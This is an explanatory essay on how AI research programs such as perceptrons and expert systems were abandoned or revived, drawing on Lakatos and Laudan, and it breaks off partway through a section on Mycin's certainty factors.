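# How AI research programs were abandoned or revived, and the evidence that moved them

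## What a research program is, and what can count against one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines to do what people need intelligence to do, such as understanding a sentence or recognizing a face. Its researchers have tried several quite different approaches since the 1950s. More than once, researchers and the governments and companies that funded them dropped one approach for another, and in some cases they returned to the abandoned approach decades later.

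Funders of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended, now face the same kind of decision. One branch of that research, interpretability, tries to explain how an AI system produces its behavior by studying the computations inside it. Researchers disagree about whether its results so far justify its cost. Earlier reversals in AI offer some evidence about how such decisions go right or wrong, but comparing them requires terms for the approaches themselves and for what it means to give one up.

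### One task, three approaches

Suppose someone wants a filter that decides whether an email is spam.

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them. A symbolic spam filter is a list of such rules, one of which might move a message to the spam folder if the subject line contains "prize" and the sender is not in the address book. Anyone can find out why a message was moved by looking up which rule applied. Most of the work is in writing the rules and handling messages where two rules conflict or none fits.

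Statistical learning fits a model with adjustable parameters, often probabilities, to data. Nobody writes a rule about prizes. Someone collects a few thousand emails that people have already sorted, and a computer counts words. Say that "prize" appears in 5% of the spam and 0.1% of the ordinary mail, which makes it 50 times as common in spam, and that "meeting" appears in 0.5% of the spam and 5% of the ordinary mail, which makes it a tenth as common. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a message with both words is spam are 50 × 0.1, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. (This treats the words as independent of each other, which they are not. Filters of this type often work well anyway.)

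A neural network is a system of simple connected units. A computer sets the strengths of the connections, called weights, by working through examples. A network that detects spam might take in a 1 for each dictionary word that appears in a message and a 0 for each word that does not. Each unit in the next layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A final unit combines the numbers it receives into a score between 0 and 1. The weights start out random. During training, the computer compares the score for each email already labeled as spam or not with the right answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, a unit in the middle may respond strongly only to some combination of words, such as "prize" together with "bank details", although nobody chose that combination and it is hard to read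 off the weights. Researchers also call this approach connectionism.

This report follows statistical filters and neural networks separately because, for long stretches of AI's history, different people worked on them, with different hopes. The two overlap, since a neural network is also a model whose parameters a computer fits to data.

### Progressive and degenerating programs

Each of these approaches is a research program, a line of work that many people pursue over years with shared core assumptions, methods and goals. In the 1960s, philosophers of science began to judge these larger units instead of single theories. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) called its unit the paradigm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* explains, a paradigm survives small changes of theory, which let Kuhn distinguish a revision from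 a wholesale rejection. In Kuhn's account, scientists in a mature field solve puzzles within a single paradigm until a revolution replaces it with another.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, kept the large unit of analysis but thought that rival programs normally exist side by side. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Alan Musgrave, he argued that every program has a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to question. Around the core is a protective belt of further assumptions that members may change freely, and they attribute failed predictions to these assumptions. A program also includes hints about how to change the belt, so its members do not have to deal with every failure as it arises.

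Lakatos's main example was Newton's physics. Its core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, which by themselves imply nothing about what an astronomer will see tonight. To predict that, the astronomer has to add assumptions about the positions and masses of the planets, the behavior of telescopes and so on, and these make up the belt. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune, close to where the calculations had placed it. Mercury strayed too, but this time they found no unknown planet. They kept Newton's laws anyway, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so. By his count, they accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly 85 years before they accepted it as a refutation, which they did only once Einstein's theory explained it.

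Lakatos judged a program by how it is repaired after a failed prediction, not by the failure itself. He considered a series of theories, each amending the one before to deal with some anomaly. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some fact that the earlier ones gave no reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. A program is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos required a confirmed prediction only now and then, not at every step.

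Niels Bohr's early quantum theory was a degenerating program in its later years. Measurements refuted its formula for the light that two-atom molecules give off, so Bohr's followers replaced the term *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1). The new formula fitted the data, but the theory gave no reason for the change, and the change led to no new discovery. Bohr's followers kept making repairs like this until wave mechanics, a rival that appeared in 1924, explained why the patched formulas worked and led to an experiment with a result that nobody had seen before.

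The distinction carries over to AI fairly well. Suppose spammers start writing "pr1ze" and their messages get past a filter's hand-written rules. The filter's author can add "pr1ze" to the list, which deals with the messages that already got through but implies nothing about any others. Or the author can add a rule that converts look-alike digits into letters before any other rule applies. The filter should then also catch "l0ttery" and "ca5h", which nobody has reported yet, and the author can check this against next week's mail. Both repairs leave the core of symbolic AI unchanged, but only the look-alike rule could count as progress.

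Lakatos's student Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact also counts as novel if the program's core was not devised to explain it, and Lakatos agreed. Under the original definition, Mercury's orbit should not have counted in favor of Einstein's theory, because it was already known when he explained it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) acknowledges that the change may look ad hoc but judges it an improvement. AI researchers apply much the same principle when they test a filter on emails that were not used to write its rules or set its weights. The testers know the right answers in advance, but nobody could have designed the filter to fit those emails.

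Lakatos's account does not fit AI perfectly, because he was writing about theories of nature, whereas an AI research program also promises useful machines at an acceptable cost. A spam filter, for example, can keep passing new tests and still cost more to maintain than the spam it removes would have cost.

### Whether the standard ever gives a reason to stop

In his 1970 essay, Lakatos held that even a degenerating record was not enough to justify dropping a program. There also had to be a rival that explained everything the old program had explained and predicted more. He probably did not hold to this consistently. He regarded Marxism as a degenerating program and, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, allowed people to give it up without a replacement.

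Lakatos also concluded that scientists should shelter a young program from an established competitor for a while, because a young program may spend years giving new explanations of old facts before it predicts anything. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of atoms, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades. It overtook that rival only in 1905, when it explained why tiny particles in a liquid jitter.

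Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and favorite opponent, argued in the same Lakatos and Musgrave volume that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. Lakatos's standard therefore has practical force only with a time limit, since otherwise nobody ever has to stop. But any limit is open to the complaint that Lakatos had made against hastier philosophers: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Scientists who keep to a limit will sometimes abandon a program that was about to recover.

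Lakatos answered that he had never meant to give scientists orders. Motterlini (2001), in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, quotes his 1971 reply to critics: "I can say whether they have made progress or not." He added that he neither could nor wished to advise them on what to work on next. His standard measures a program's record so far and gives some idea of the risk in continuing. A scientist may reasonably take that risk, provided he admits how poor the record is. Feyerabend was not satisfied, and compared the position to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone.

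Lakatos did not stick to this position either. In another paper of 1971, which Motterlini also quotes, he wrote that journal editors should refuse papers from the supporters of a degenerating program, and that "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." This is hard to read as anything but advice, and it is addressed to the people whose decisions can end a program. The surviving letters between Lakatos and Feyerabend contain threats to demolish Feyerabend but no developed answer to him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the dilemma as an open problem.

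Following Lakatos's advice to foundations would have gone badly in at least one case. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, assessed two programs that tried to explain why groups of people differ in their average IQ scores, one by environment and the other by heredity. He judged the environmental program to be degenerating by comparison. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen steeply from one generation to the next within the same populations. Heredity could not account for the rise, and the environmental program took the lead. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's judgment would have stopped funding it. This single case shows that a careful appraisal can be wrong, but not how often, which a funder would also want to know.

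Grants run out, so funders set time limits on research programs whether or not philosophers have a good rule for choosing them. Feyerabend is probably right that no general rule determines when to abandon a program, but some dates may still be more sensible than others.

### Accepting a program and pursuing it

Part of the trouble is that Lakatos used "reject" for two decisions, whether to believe a program's central claims and whether to keep working on it. He wrote in 1970 that to reject a program means to cease working on it. But a person can think the claims are false, or at least unproven, and still have good reason to work on the program.

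Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, distinguished the context of acceptance from the context of pursuit. *Rationally warranted promise*, a recent paper on how scientists should choose what to work on, uses his terms. In the context of acceptance, scientists decide whether to believe a theory, or at least to rely on it as the best one available, while in the context of pursuit they decide whether to spend time and money developing it. A company might accept that its statistical spam filter is the best there is, run all its mail through it, and still pay two engineers to work on a neural network that does worse.

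Laudan also offered a test for when to pursue a line of research. According to von Eckardt's (1990) summary in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, pursuit is rational if the line's rate of progress is higher than any rival's, where progress means how effectively its theories solve problems over time. Suppose an old program has solved 80 problems and now solves one more each year, while a young one has solved 10 and now solves four more each year. The old program has solved more in total, but by Laudan's test it is rational to pursue the young one. Researchers can therefore have good reason to work on a new program before they believe its theories.

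Von Eckardt criticized the test with a particular dispute in mind, over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. One problem, which matters a great deal for funders, is that a program's rate of progress depends partly on how many people work on it and what equipment they have. If funders withdraw, the rate falls, and the fall then looks like evidence that they were right to withdraw. The test also can't be applied to a program too new to have a rate of progress.

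Which program to pursue also depends on goals. A company that needs a working filter by spring and a university department that wants to understand language may reasonably choose different programs based on the same evidence. The choice also arises for old programs, and AI researchers have reconsidered some that everyone had given up long before.

Funders decide only which programs should be pursued. A grant agency has to choose what to pay for next year and how to divide the budget among rival programs, but it doesn't have to decide whether intelligence consists of rules or of weights. Philosophers and economists have built formal models of how to divide resources among rivals. An argument that a program's core assumptions are false is relevant to the agency's choice, but so are the program's cost, its prospects and what else the money could buy.

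### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence come up again and again when AI researchers and their funders argue about whether to continue a program:

- A proof of what a method cannot do, for example that no choice of weights would let a certain kind of network compute a certain function, however long it trained.
- An estimate of cost, in which someone calculates that a method would need more computing time, more hand-written rules or more labeled examples than anyone could supply.
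- A loss to a baseline, meaning that the simplest or best existing method does as well or better on the same task with the same scoring.
- A stalled or rising trend, when results over several years flatten out or keep improving.
- Commercial failure, when customers stop buying what a program produces, or find that it costs more to keep running than it saves.
- A change in computers or data, when faster machines or larger collections of examples make an old method work with little or no change to the ideas behind it.

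## Perceptrons and the turn away from neural networks, 1957 to 1972

In 1957, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began to develop the perceptron, a neural network, at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book containing the best-known proof of what an AI method cannot do. Many AI researchers later treated the book as the reason work on neural networks nearly stopped. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed people on both sides and found that two of the three main American groups had given up several years before the book came out.

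### How a perceptron learns

The basic part of a perceptron is a threshold unit. Like the units in the neural spam filter, it adds up its weighted inputs, but its output can only be 1 or 0. It outputs 1, or "fires", if the sum reaches a threshold. With inputs *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and a threshold θ, the unit fires if

*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … ≥ θ

To train the unit, someone shows it an example and compares its output with the right answer. If the output is right, nothing changes. If the unit did not fire when it should have, the weight of every active input rises by a fixed amount and the threshold falls by the same amount. If it fired when it should not have, the weights of the active inputs fall and the threshold rises.

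Suppose a unit has two light sensors, A and B, and should fire when at least one of them is lit. Both weights start at 0 and the threshold at 1, and each correction changes them by 1. The trainer goes through the four cases in the same order every time: neither lit, B lit, A lit, both lit. The unit makes four mistakes:

| Mistake | Lit | Sum | Threshold | Output | Right answer | New weights (A, B) | New threshold |
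|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

After the fourth correction it gets all four cases right, and nothing changes any more.

Rosenblatt's 1960 convergence theorem guarantees that the perceptron's learning rule will find weights and a threshold that give the right answer for every example, provided that such a setting exists and every example keeps recurring. The rule finds it after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting values. Minsky later said that he did not believe this at first, and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

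Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof with a geometric interpretation. The standard version of the argument treats the threshold as one more weight, represents all the weights together as an arrow in space, and starts them at zero. By assumption, some arrow of length 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least γ. Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of that arrow, so *k* corrections move them at least *k*γ. A correction happens only when the current weights give the wrong answer, so it adds at most *R*² to their squared length, where *R* is the length of the longest example. After *k* corrections, their length is therefore at most *R*√*k*. Since *k*γ cannot be greater than *R*√*k*, there can be at most (*R*/γ)² corrections.

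The theorem does not help determine whether a working setting exists. Even if one does, the margin may be so small that training takes far too long, and the theorem guarantees nothing about examples the unit has not seen.

### The Mark I and what its makers promised

Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I, a perceptron that filled a room. It had a camera with 400 photoresistors, in a 20-by-20 grid, where the film would normally be. Wires ran from this "retina" to 512 association units in an effectively random pattern, with up to 40 wires to each unit. An association unit switched on if enough of its wires carried a signal, though signals on some wires counted against switching on. This first layer did not learn. The adjustable weights were on the association units' outputs, one for each unit. These weighted outputs fed eight response units, which gave the machine's answer.

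Each weight in the Mark I Perceptron was a voltage control turned by its own small motor. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explains that the positions of these 512 controls were the machine's memory, and that a control turned about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute at full voltage. To train the machine, an operator showed it a picture, flipped a switch for each response unit that was wrong, and checked every few seconds whether the motors had turned the controls far enough to correct the errors.

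Publicity for the perceptron began before the machine was built. In July 1958 Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the Office of Naval Research (ONR), held a press event in Washington, where he simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. In 97 of 100 trials, the program correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence. Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged the coverage. The *Times* also reported his prediction that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and in 1959 he wrote that the machine could have original ideas.

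Rosenblatt described the project's main objective as a system that could recognize similarities, such as identifying a man in any posture or costume, even from an image it had never seen. The simple perceptron could not do this because it classified pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina. A square on the left and a square on the right have no points in common, so training on one did not help it recognize the other. If the demonstration in Washington had used squares and triangles of about the same size, placed at random on either side, the program could not have told them apart.

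Rosenblatt's book *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) lists fifteen open problems. He found two of them especially baffling: separating a figure from its background, and recognizing relations such as one object being inside another. Exaggerated claims do not explain the fall of neural networks very well, since symbolic AI attracted them too and remained the dominant approach. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, though Minsky denied having said it.

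### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had worked on neural networks before he became a leader of symbolic AI, and he had attended high school with Rosenblatt. The two argued publicly at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Papert, a South African mathematician, came to MIT in 1963, and he and Minsky set out to establish exactly what perceptrons could and could not do.

The simplest limit is the exclusive-or. Take the unit with two light sensors again, but now require it to stay silent when both are lit, so that it fires only when exactly one is. No weights will do this:

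- With neither sensor lit the sum is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so the threshold is greater than 0.
- With only A lit it must fire, so A's weight is at least the threshold. The same goes for B.
- With both lit, the sum is then at least twice the threshold. Twice a positive number is more than the number itself, so the unit fires when it should stay silent.

It was already well known by 1969 that single-layer networks cannot compute the exclusive-or. J. K. Hawkins used this example in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of such networks, and noted that the share of functions they can compute becomes vanishingly small as inputs are added. One threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two on-off inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. A machine like the Mark I, whose association units come before the adjustable weights, can compute the exclusive-or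 if one of those units happens to fire only when both sensors are lit. A large negative weight on that unit solves the problem.

Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the retina each association unit needs input from. If one unit can receive input from the whole retina, a perceptron can compute nearly anything, but that unit then does the hard part of the computation. They considered perceptrons interesting only if many units each received input from a small part of the retina and the response unit combined their outputs.

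Parity, whether the number of lit points is odd or even, is the worst case. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron computing it needs at least one association unit that takes input from every point on the retina. Suppose each unit takes input from at most *k* of the *n* points. Rearranging the points does not change how many are lit, so one can average the perceptron's weighted sum over every possible rearrangement and the perceptron will still work. The averaged sum depends only on the number of lit points, and it is a polynomial in that number of degree at most *k*. As the number of lit points goes from 0 to *n*, the right answer changes at every step, so the sum has to cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree at most *k* can cross it at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

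The other main result concerned connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert first considered units that each receive input from only a small circle of the retina, and needed just four figures to show that these units cannot determine connectedness. Each figure can consist of three long horizontal bars, one above the other, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate. If one goes up and the other down, the three bars form a single piece.

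The bars are too long for any one unit to cover both ends. The response unit's total is therefore the sum of a part that depends on the left link, a part that depends on the right link, and a constant. With both links up, the figure is in two pieces, so the total must be below the threshold. Moving either link down on its own connects the figure, so it must raise the total to the threshold or beyond. If both links move down, the two increases add up and the response unit fires, even though the figure is in two pieces again. This is the same exclusive-or problem as before, with links instead of sensors.

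Minsky and Papert spent months on a harder proof, which covered units that can take input from points anywhere on the retina, as long as each uses only a limited number. For connectedness, that number has to grow without limit as the retina grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would need input from many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert also pointed out that an ordinary computer program can test for both parity and connectedness with simple steps, and they were surprised by how little memory the connectedness test needed.

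H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two spirals, one connected and one not, that readers could hardly tell apart. This is a fair answer if the aim is to model the brain, and Rosenblatt's aim was close to that. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, quote him saying in 1960 that "we are interested in duplicating human learning, if it is possible". The answer is weaker if the aim is to build a useful machine. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was building a perceptron-like machine for the US Army, and its engineers had reported in 1966 that they had particular trouble with overlapping figures, a practical version of the connectedness problem.

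All these proofs apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the exclusive-or problem by adding a unit that fires only when both sensors are lit and sends a strong negative signal to the output unit. Researchers had known this for years, but they had no rule by which a network could learn such weights in both layers from examples. Minsky and Papert offered no theorem on this question. They wrote that there was no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to networks with more layers, and they mentioned "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful convergence theorem.

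### Why the groups had already stopped

Training several layers is hard because the examples give the right answer only for the final output, not for the units in the middle. When the output is wrong, any of those units may be at fault. Threshold units make this worse because a small change to a weight in the first layer usually leaves every output unchanged, so the trainer cannot tell whether the change helped.

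Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University partly solved the problem of training multilayer networks. In 1960 Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published a training rule in which the size of each correction depends on the size of the error. They then built a network in which several adjustable units voted and the majority decided. If the majority was wrong, they corrected whichever of the mistaken units was closest to changing its vote. This worked because the second layer, which counted the votes, was fixed and they knew what it did. When they made the second layer adjustable too, they had some success with a network of four units but found no general rule. "We tried to adapt multilayer networks," Widrow told Olazaran, "and tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded."

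Meanwhile the same training rule was working well in other applications. By about 1965 Widrow was using it in antennas that learned to ignore a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow moved into this kind of work because it was producing results. He also changed the meaning of "adaline", the name of his unit, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element", because neural networks were no longer popular.

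The group at SRI had built the largest machine of the period, Minos, with 6,600 adjustable weights made from magnetic cores. In one early test, it had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes, when the projector broke. These errors were on the training slides, and it would normally have done worse on new ones. Charles Rosen, who led the project, told Olazaran that his group never managed to train more than one layer automatically, that this was "most critical", and that everybody knew it.

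Money for Minos was running out by 1965. Rosen's group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group spent 18 months to two years persuading the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pay for Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its movements with symbolic methods. Rosen remembered this as difficult, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his group's background.

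Rosenblatt continued his research at Cornell University, where he had moved in 1959. *System and Circuit Designs for the Tobermory Perceptron* (Nagy, 1963), a report to ONR and the National Science Foundation, described Tobermory, the second machine his group designed there. Rosenblatt also studied networks with more layers and with connections inside a layer, but he had no general training method for them either, and he became more and more isolated. He died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

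Funding made it harder for anyone to take his place. ARPA supplied about 75% of US funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, and it concentrated the money, and the computers that came with it, on a few symbolic AI centers at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Rosenblatt depended largely on ONR, which gave him less support than ARPA gave symbolic AI. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* names Marvin Denicoff, ONR's director of information sciences, as Olazaran's source for the size of that gap. The SRI group had no computer for simulating networks until June 1964, four years into its project, so until then it could test an idea only by building it.

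### The official history and the missing training method

In a later article, Olazaran gave the name "official history" to the usual story, that Minsky and Papert showed progress with neural networks was impossible and so researchers had to abandon them. He argued that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI was establishing itself as a field, with its own funding and authorities, and that the evidence had been open to several interpretations among the researchers themselves.

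The dates support him. Minsky had been making his main objections in public since about 1960, and Olazaran's interviewees said these had done their damage by the middle of the decade. *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early collection of AI papers, left out neural networks because its editors found progress on them "barely discernible". *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, so it could not have caused the decisions that Widrow and Rosen made in about 1965, though it may well have discouraged people from returning to the field. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

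Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, supports part of the thesis too. He admits that "some hostility" lay behind the research, and that he and Minsky were partly trying to stop money and effort from going into what they considered misleading applications. He compares the two of them to the huntsman who was sent to kill Snow White and brought back the heart of a pig. Readers took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, he writes, but it proved much less than that, and it was misleading to suggest that single-layer networks were the heart of the approach. He blames this reading on a habit in AI of judging whole kinds of machine at once, and says that more than half of the book is about things perceptrons can do. Papert had a reputation to protect, but his concession is easier to believe because it counts against his own book.

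Olazaran goes further, following a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, and that the winning side's technical superiority results from the settlement and cannot be its cause. His own interviews fit this view badly. Widrow and Rosen both wanted neural networks to work, and both knew independently of Minsky that they could not train a second layer. Widrow thought the book was good mathematics, but he considered the limits it proved mostly irrelevant to his group, which was already working on more complicated networks than the book covered. Competition for money and prestige did not create this training problem, but it helps explain why so few people took it up after 1965.

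Computing power may have mattered less than expected. Papert thought that the demonstrations that revived neural networks in the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". In one, a network learned the exclusive-or after being shown examples 2,232 times. Papert argues from this that the revival was mostly a matter of intellectual fashion, but his argument rules out only computing power as an explanation. The networks of the 1980s learned by backpropagation, which adjusts every layer at once, and none of the three groups had that method in the 1960s.

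### What the evidence of 1969 supported

A funder in 1969 had good reason to refuse money for a larger Mark I. The theorems in *Perceptrons* showed that adding more units of the same kind would not help with connectedness unless each unit also took input from more of the picture, and the test results from SRI were poor. Minsky and Papert were right about the machines that people had built and wanted money to enlarge.

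The evidence did not show that networks with several adjustable layers were unable to learn. It consisted of an intuitive judgment, which *Perceptrons* labeled as one, and a few years of failed attempts by three groups. The failures deserve more weight than the judgment. They gave Widrow a sound reason to work on antennas instead, but they were weak grounds for an entire field to drop the question, especially since one of the groups had spent most of those years without a computer. In Laudan's terms, there was little reason in 1969 to accept that neural networks would lead to intelligent machines, but there was still a case for pursuing the narrow problem of how to train a second layer. That work needed a few mathematicians and some computer time, and would probably have cost much less than building another large motor-driven machine.

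## Expert systems, from first successes to the collapse of their market, 1965 to 1993

By 1970 symbolic AI had most of the field's money, but its general-purpose programs still worked only on small problems. In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and a group at Edinburgh was pressing to buy an American computer. In 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent 39 working days on his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*. The council published it in 1973 with comments by four other scientists, in a volume usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

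### Lighthill's objection to general search

Many symbolic programs of the time worked by search. To prove a theorem or plan a robot's movements, such a program tried sequences of steps until one reached the goal. Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program can choose among 10 steps at each point, there are 100 sequences of two steps and 10 billion sequences of ten. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

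Lighthill found that the successful programs contained a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of problem. After 25 years of work, chess programs played about as well as members of English county clubs, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the formulas for judging a position. He considered a general-purpose problem solver "as remote as ever".

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Automation and computer models of the brain had both produced respectable results, but he thought the first belonged with engineering and the second with biology. Supporters of a third category, work on robots and general problem solving, justified it as a bridge between the other two that would serve both. Lighthill thought this work was failing to connect them, and without that connection he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

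Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT, had made many researchers hopeful again. It followed typed English commands and answered questions about colored blocks on a simulated table. Lighthill admired it, but he pointed out that it needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to widen the subject. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had scripted the famous dialogue carefully and that the program was never reliable even within its world of blocks.

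In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, stressed that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. His more serious objection was to Lighthill's standard for giving up. McCarthy (1990) recalled a debate at the Royal Institution where he said that physicists had studied turbulence for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. Other researchers kept working on it and made considerable advances. The BBC left this exchange out of its broadcast, so the story depends on an opponent's memory, but it fits what Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in Lighthill's papers. Throughout his career, Lighthill held that the best research stays close to practical problems. That is a defensible way to spend a small budget, but it disfavors basic science that takes decades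 to produce practical results.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong steer". According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds to withdraw money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important center for AI. Michie's own report to the council a few years earlier had drawn much the same map of the field as Lighthill's, with a question mark on the bridge.

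The Lighthill report damaged confidence in AI in Britain for almost a decade. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) explains how it could have influenced people who never read it. Lam, a former civil servant, had sat on a research funding board and noticed that its members were often at a loss until someone offered a strong opinion. The report's reputation gave such boards an opinion to follow. Lam concluded that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. Lighthill's remark that computer recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" still seemed right in 1990, but by 1996 commercial machines were using a neural network to read handwritten checks.

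Many histories go further and describe a "first AI winter", a general collapse of funding and interest from about 1974 to 1980. Senator (2026) repeats this account in *Implications for AI Research*. Haigh rejects it in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He found that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, growing much faster than the society as a whole. American AI laboratories did face tighter conditions, but Haigh points to a cause unrelated to Lighthill. In 1973, after years of concern about military influence on universities, Congress barred ARPA from funding work with no direct military purpose, and the agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA.

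Because membership fees are small, a society can grow even when its members are short of research money. Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories that relied on DARPA may have suffered. His membership figures are still good evidence against a worldwide collapse. That leaves a real but mostly British setback, which began with a funder that already wanted to make cuts.

### Dendral and the case for specialist knowledge

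Some researchers had already begun to replace general reasoning with specialist knowledge. In 1965, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the biologist Joshua Lederberg started work at Stanford on Dendral, a program that identifies a chemical compound from its formula and mass spectrum. A mass spectrum is a record of the masses of the fragments that the compound's molecules break into.

A chemical formula alone leaves far too many possible structures. There are 366,319 ways to connect 20 carbon and 42 hydrogen atoms into a molecule, even before counting mirror images. Dendral used chemists' rules about how molecules break apart to eliminate most candidates, then listed the rest in order of plausibility. Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, observed in his *Foreword* to a book about Dendral's successor that Dendral still centered on a search. The chemists' knowledge kept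 that search small. If rules cut the options at each step from 10 to 2, a ten-step search covers 1,024 sequences instead of 10 billion.

Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. Lighthill called one of them, Dendral, an excellent example of successful work, so he agreed with the builders of expert systems about the main lesson of the previous 25 years.

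### How Mycin reached a conclusion

In the 1970s Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Mycin, which advised doctors on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. Its knowledge base eventually held about 500 rules, each giving a conclusion to draw if certain conditions held. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules and contained no medical knowledge.

The engine worked backward from a goal, a method called backward chaining. Suppose the goal is to determine whether *Pseudomonas*, a dangerous bacterium, is causing an infection. The engine looks up every rule with *Pseudomonas* in its conclusion. One of them might apply if the bacterium is rod-shaped and the patient has serious burns. The engine then looks for rules that establish the bacterium's shape and applies those in the same way. If there are none, it displays a question for the doctor. *Major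 Lessons from This Work*, a review by Mycin's builders, reports their surprise that such a simple method was enough for expert-level results.

Keeping the rules separate from the rest of the program had practical advantages. A doctor could ask why a question had appeared, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. The builders could also remove the medical rules and sell or lend the empty program, called a shell, to people in other fields. To fill a shell, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases, traced each wrong answer to the rule responsible and went back to the specialist. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

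Medical rules are rarely certain, so most of Mycin's carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. If two rules with positive factors *X* and *Y* supported the same conclusion, the engine combined them as

*X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second rule closes 40% of that gap. The order of the two rules does not matter.

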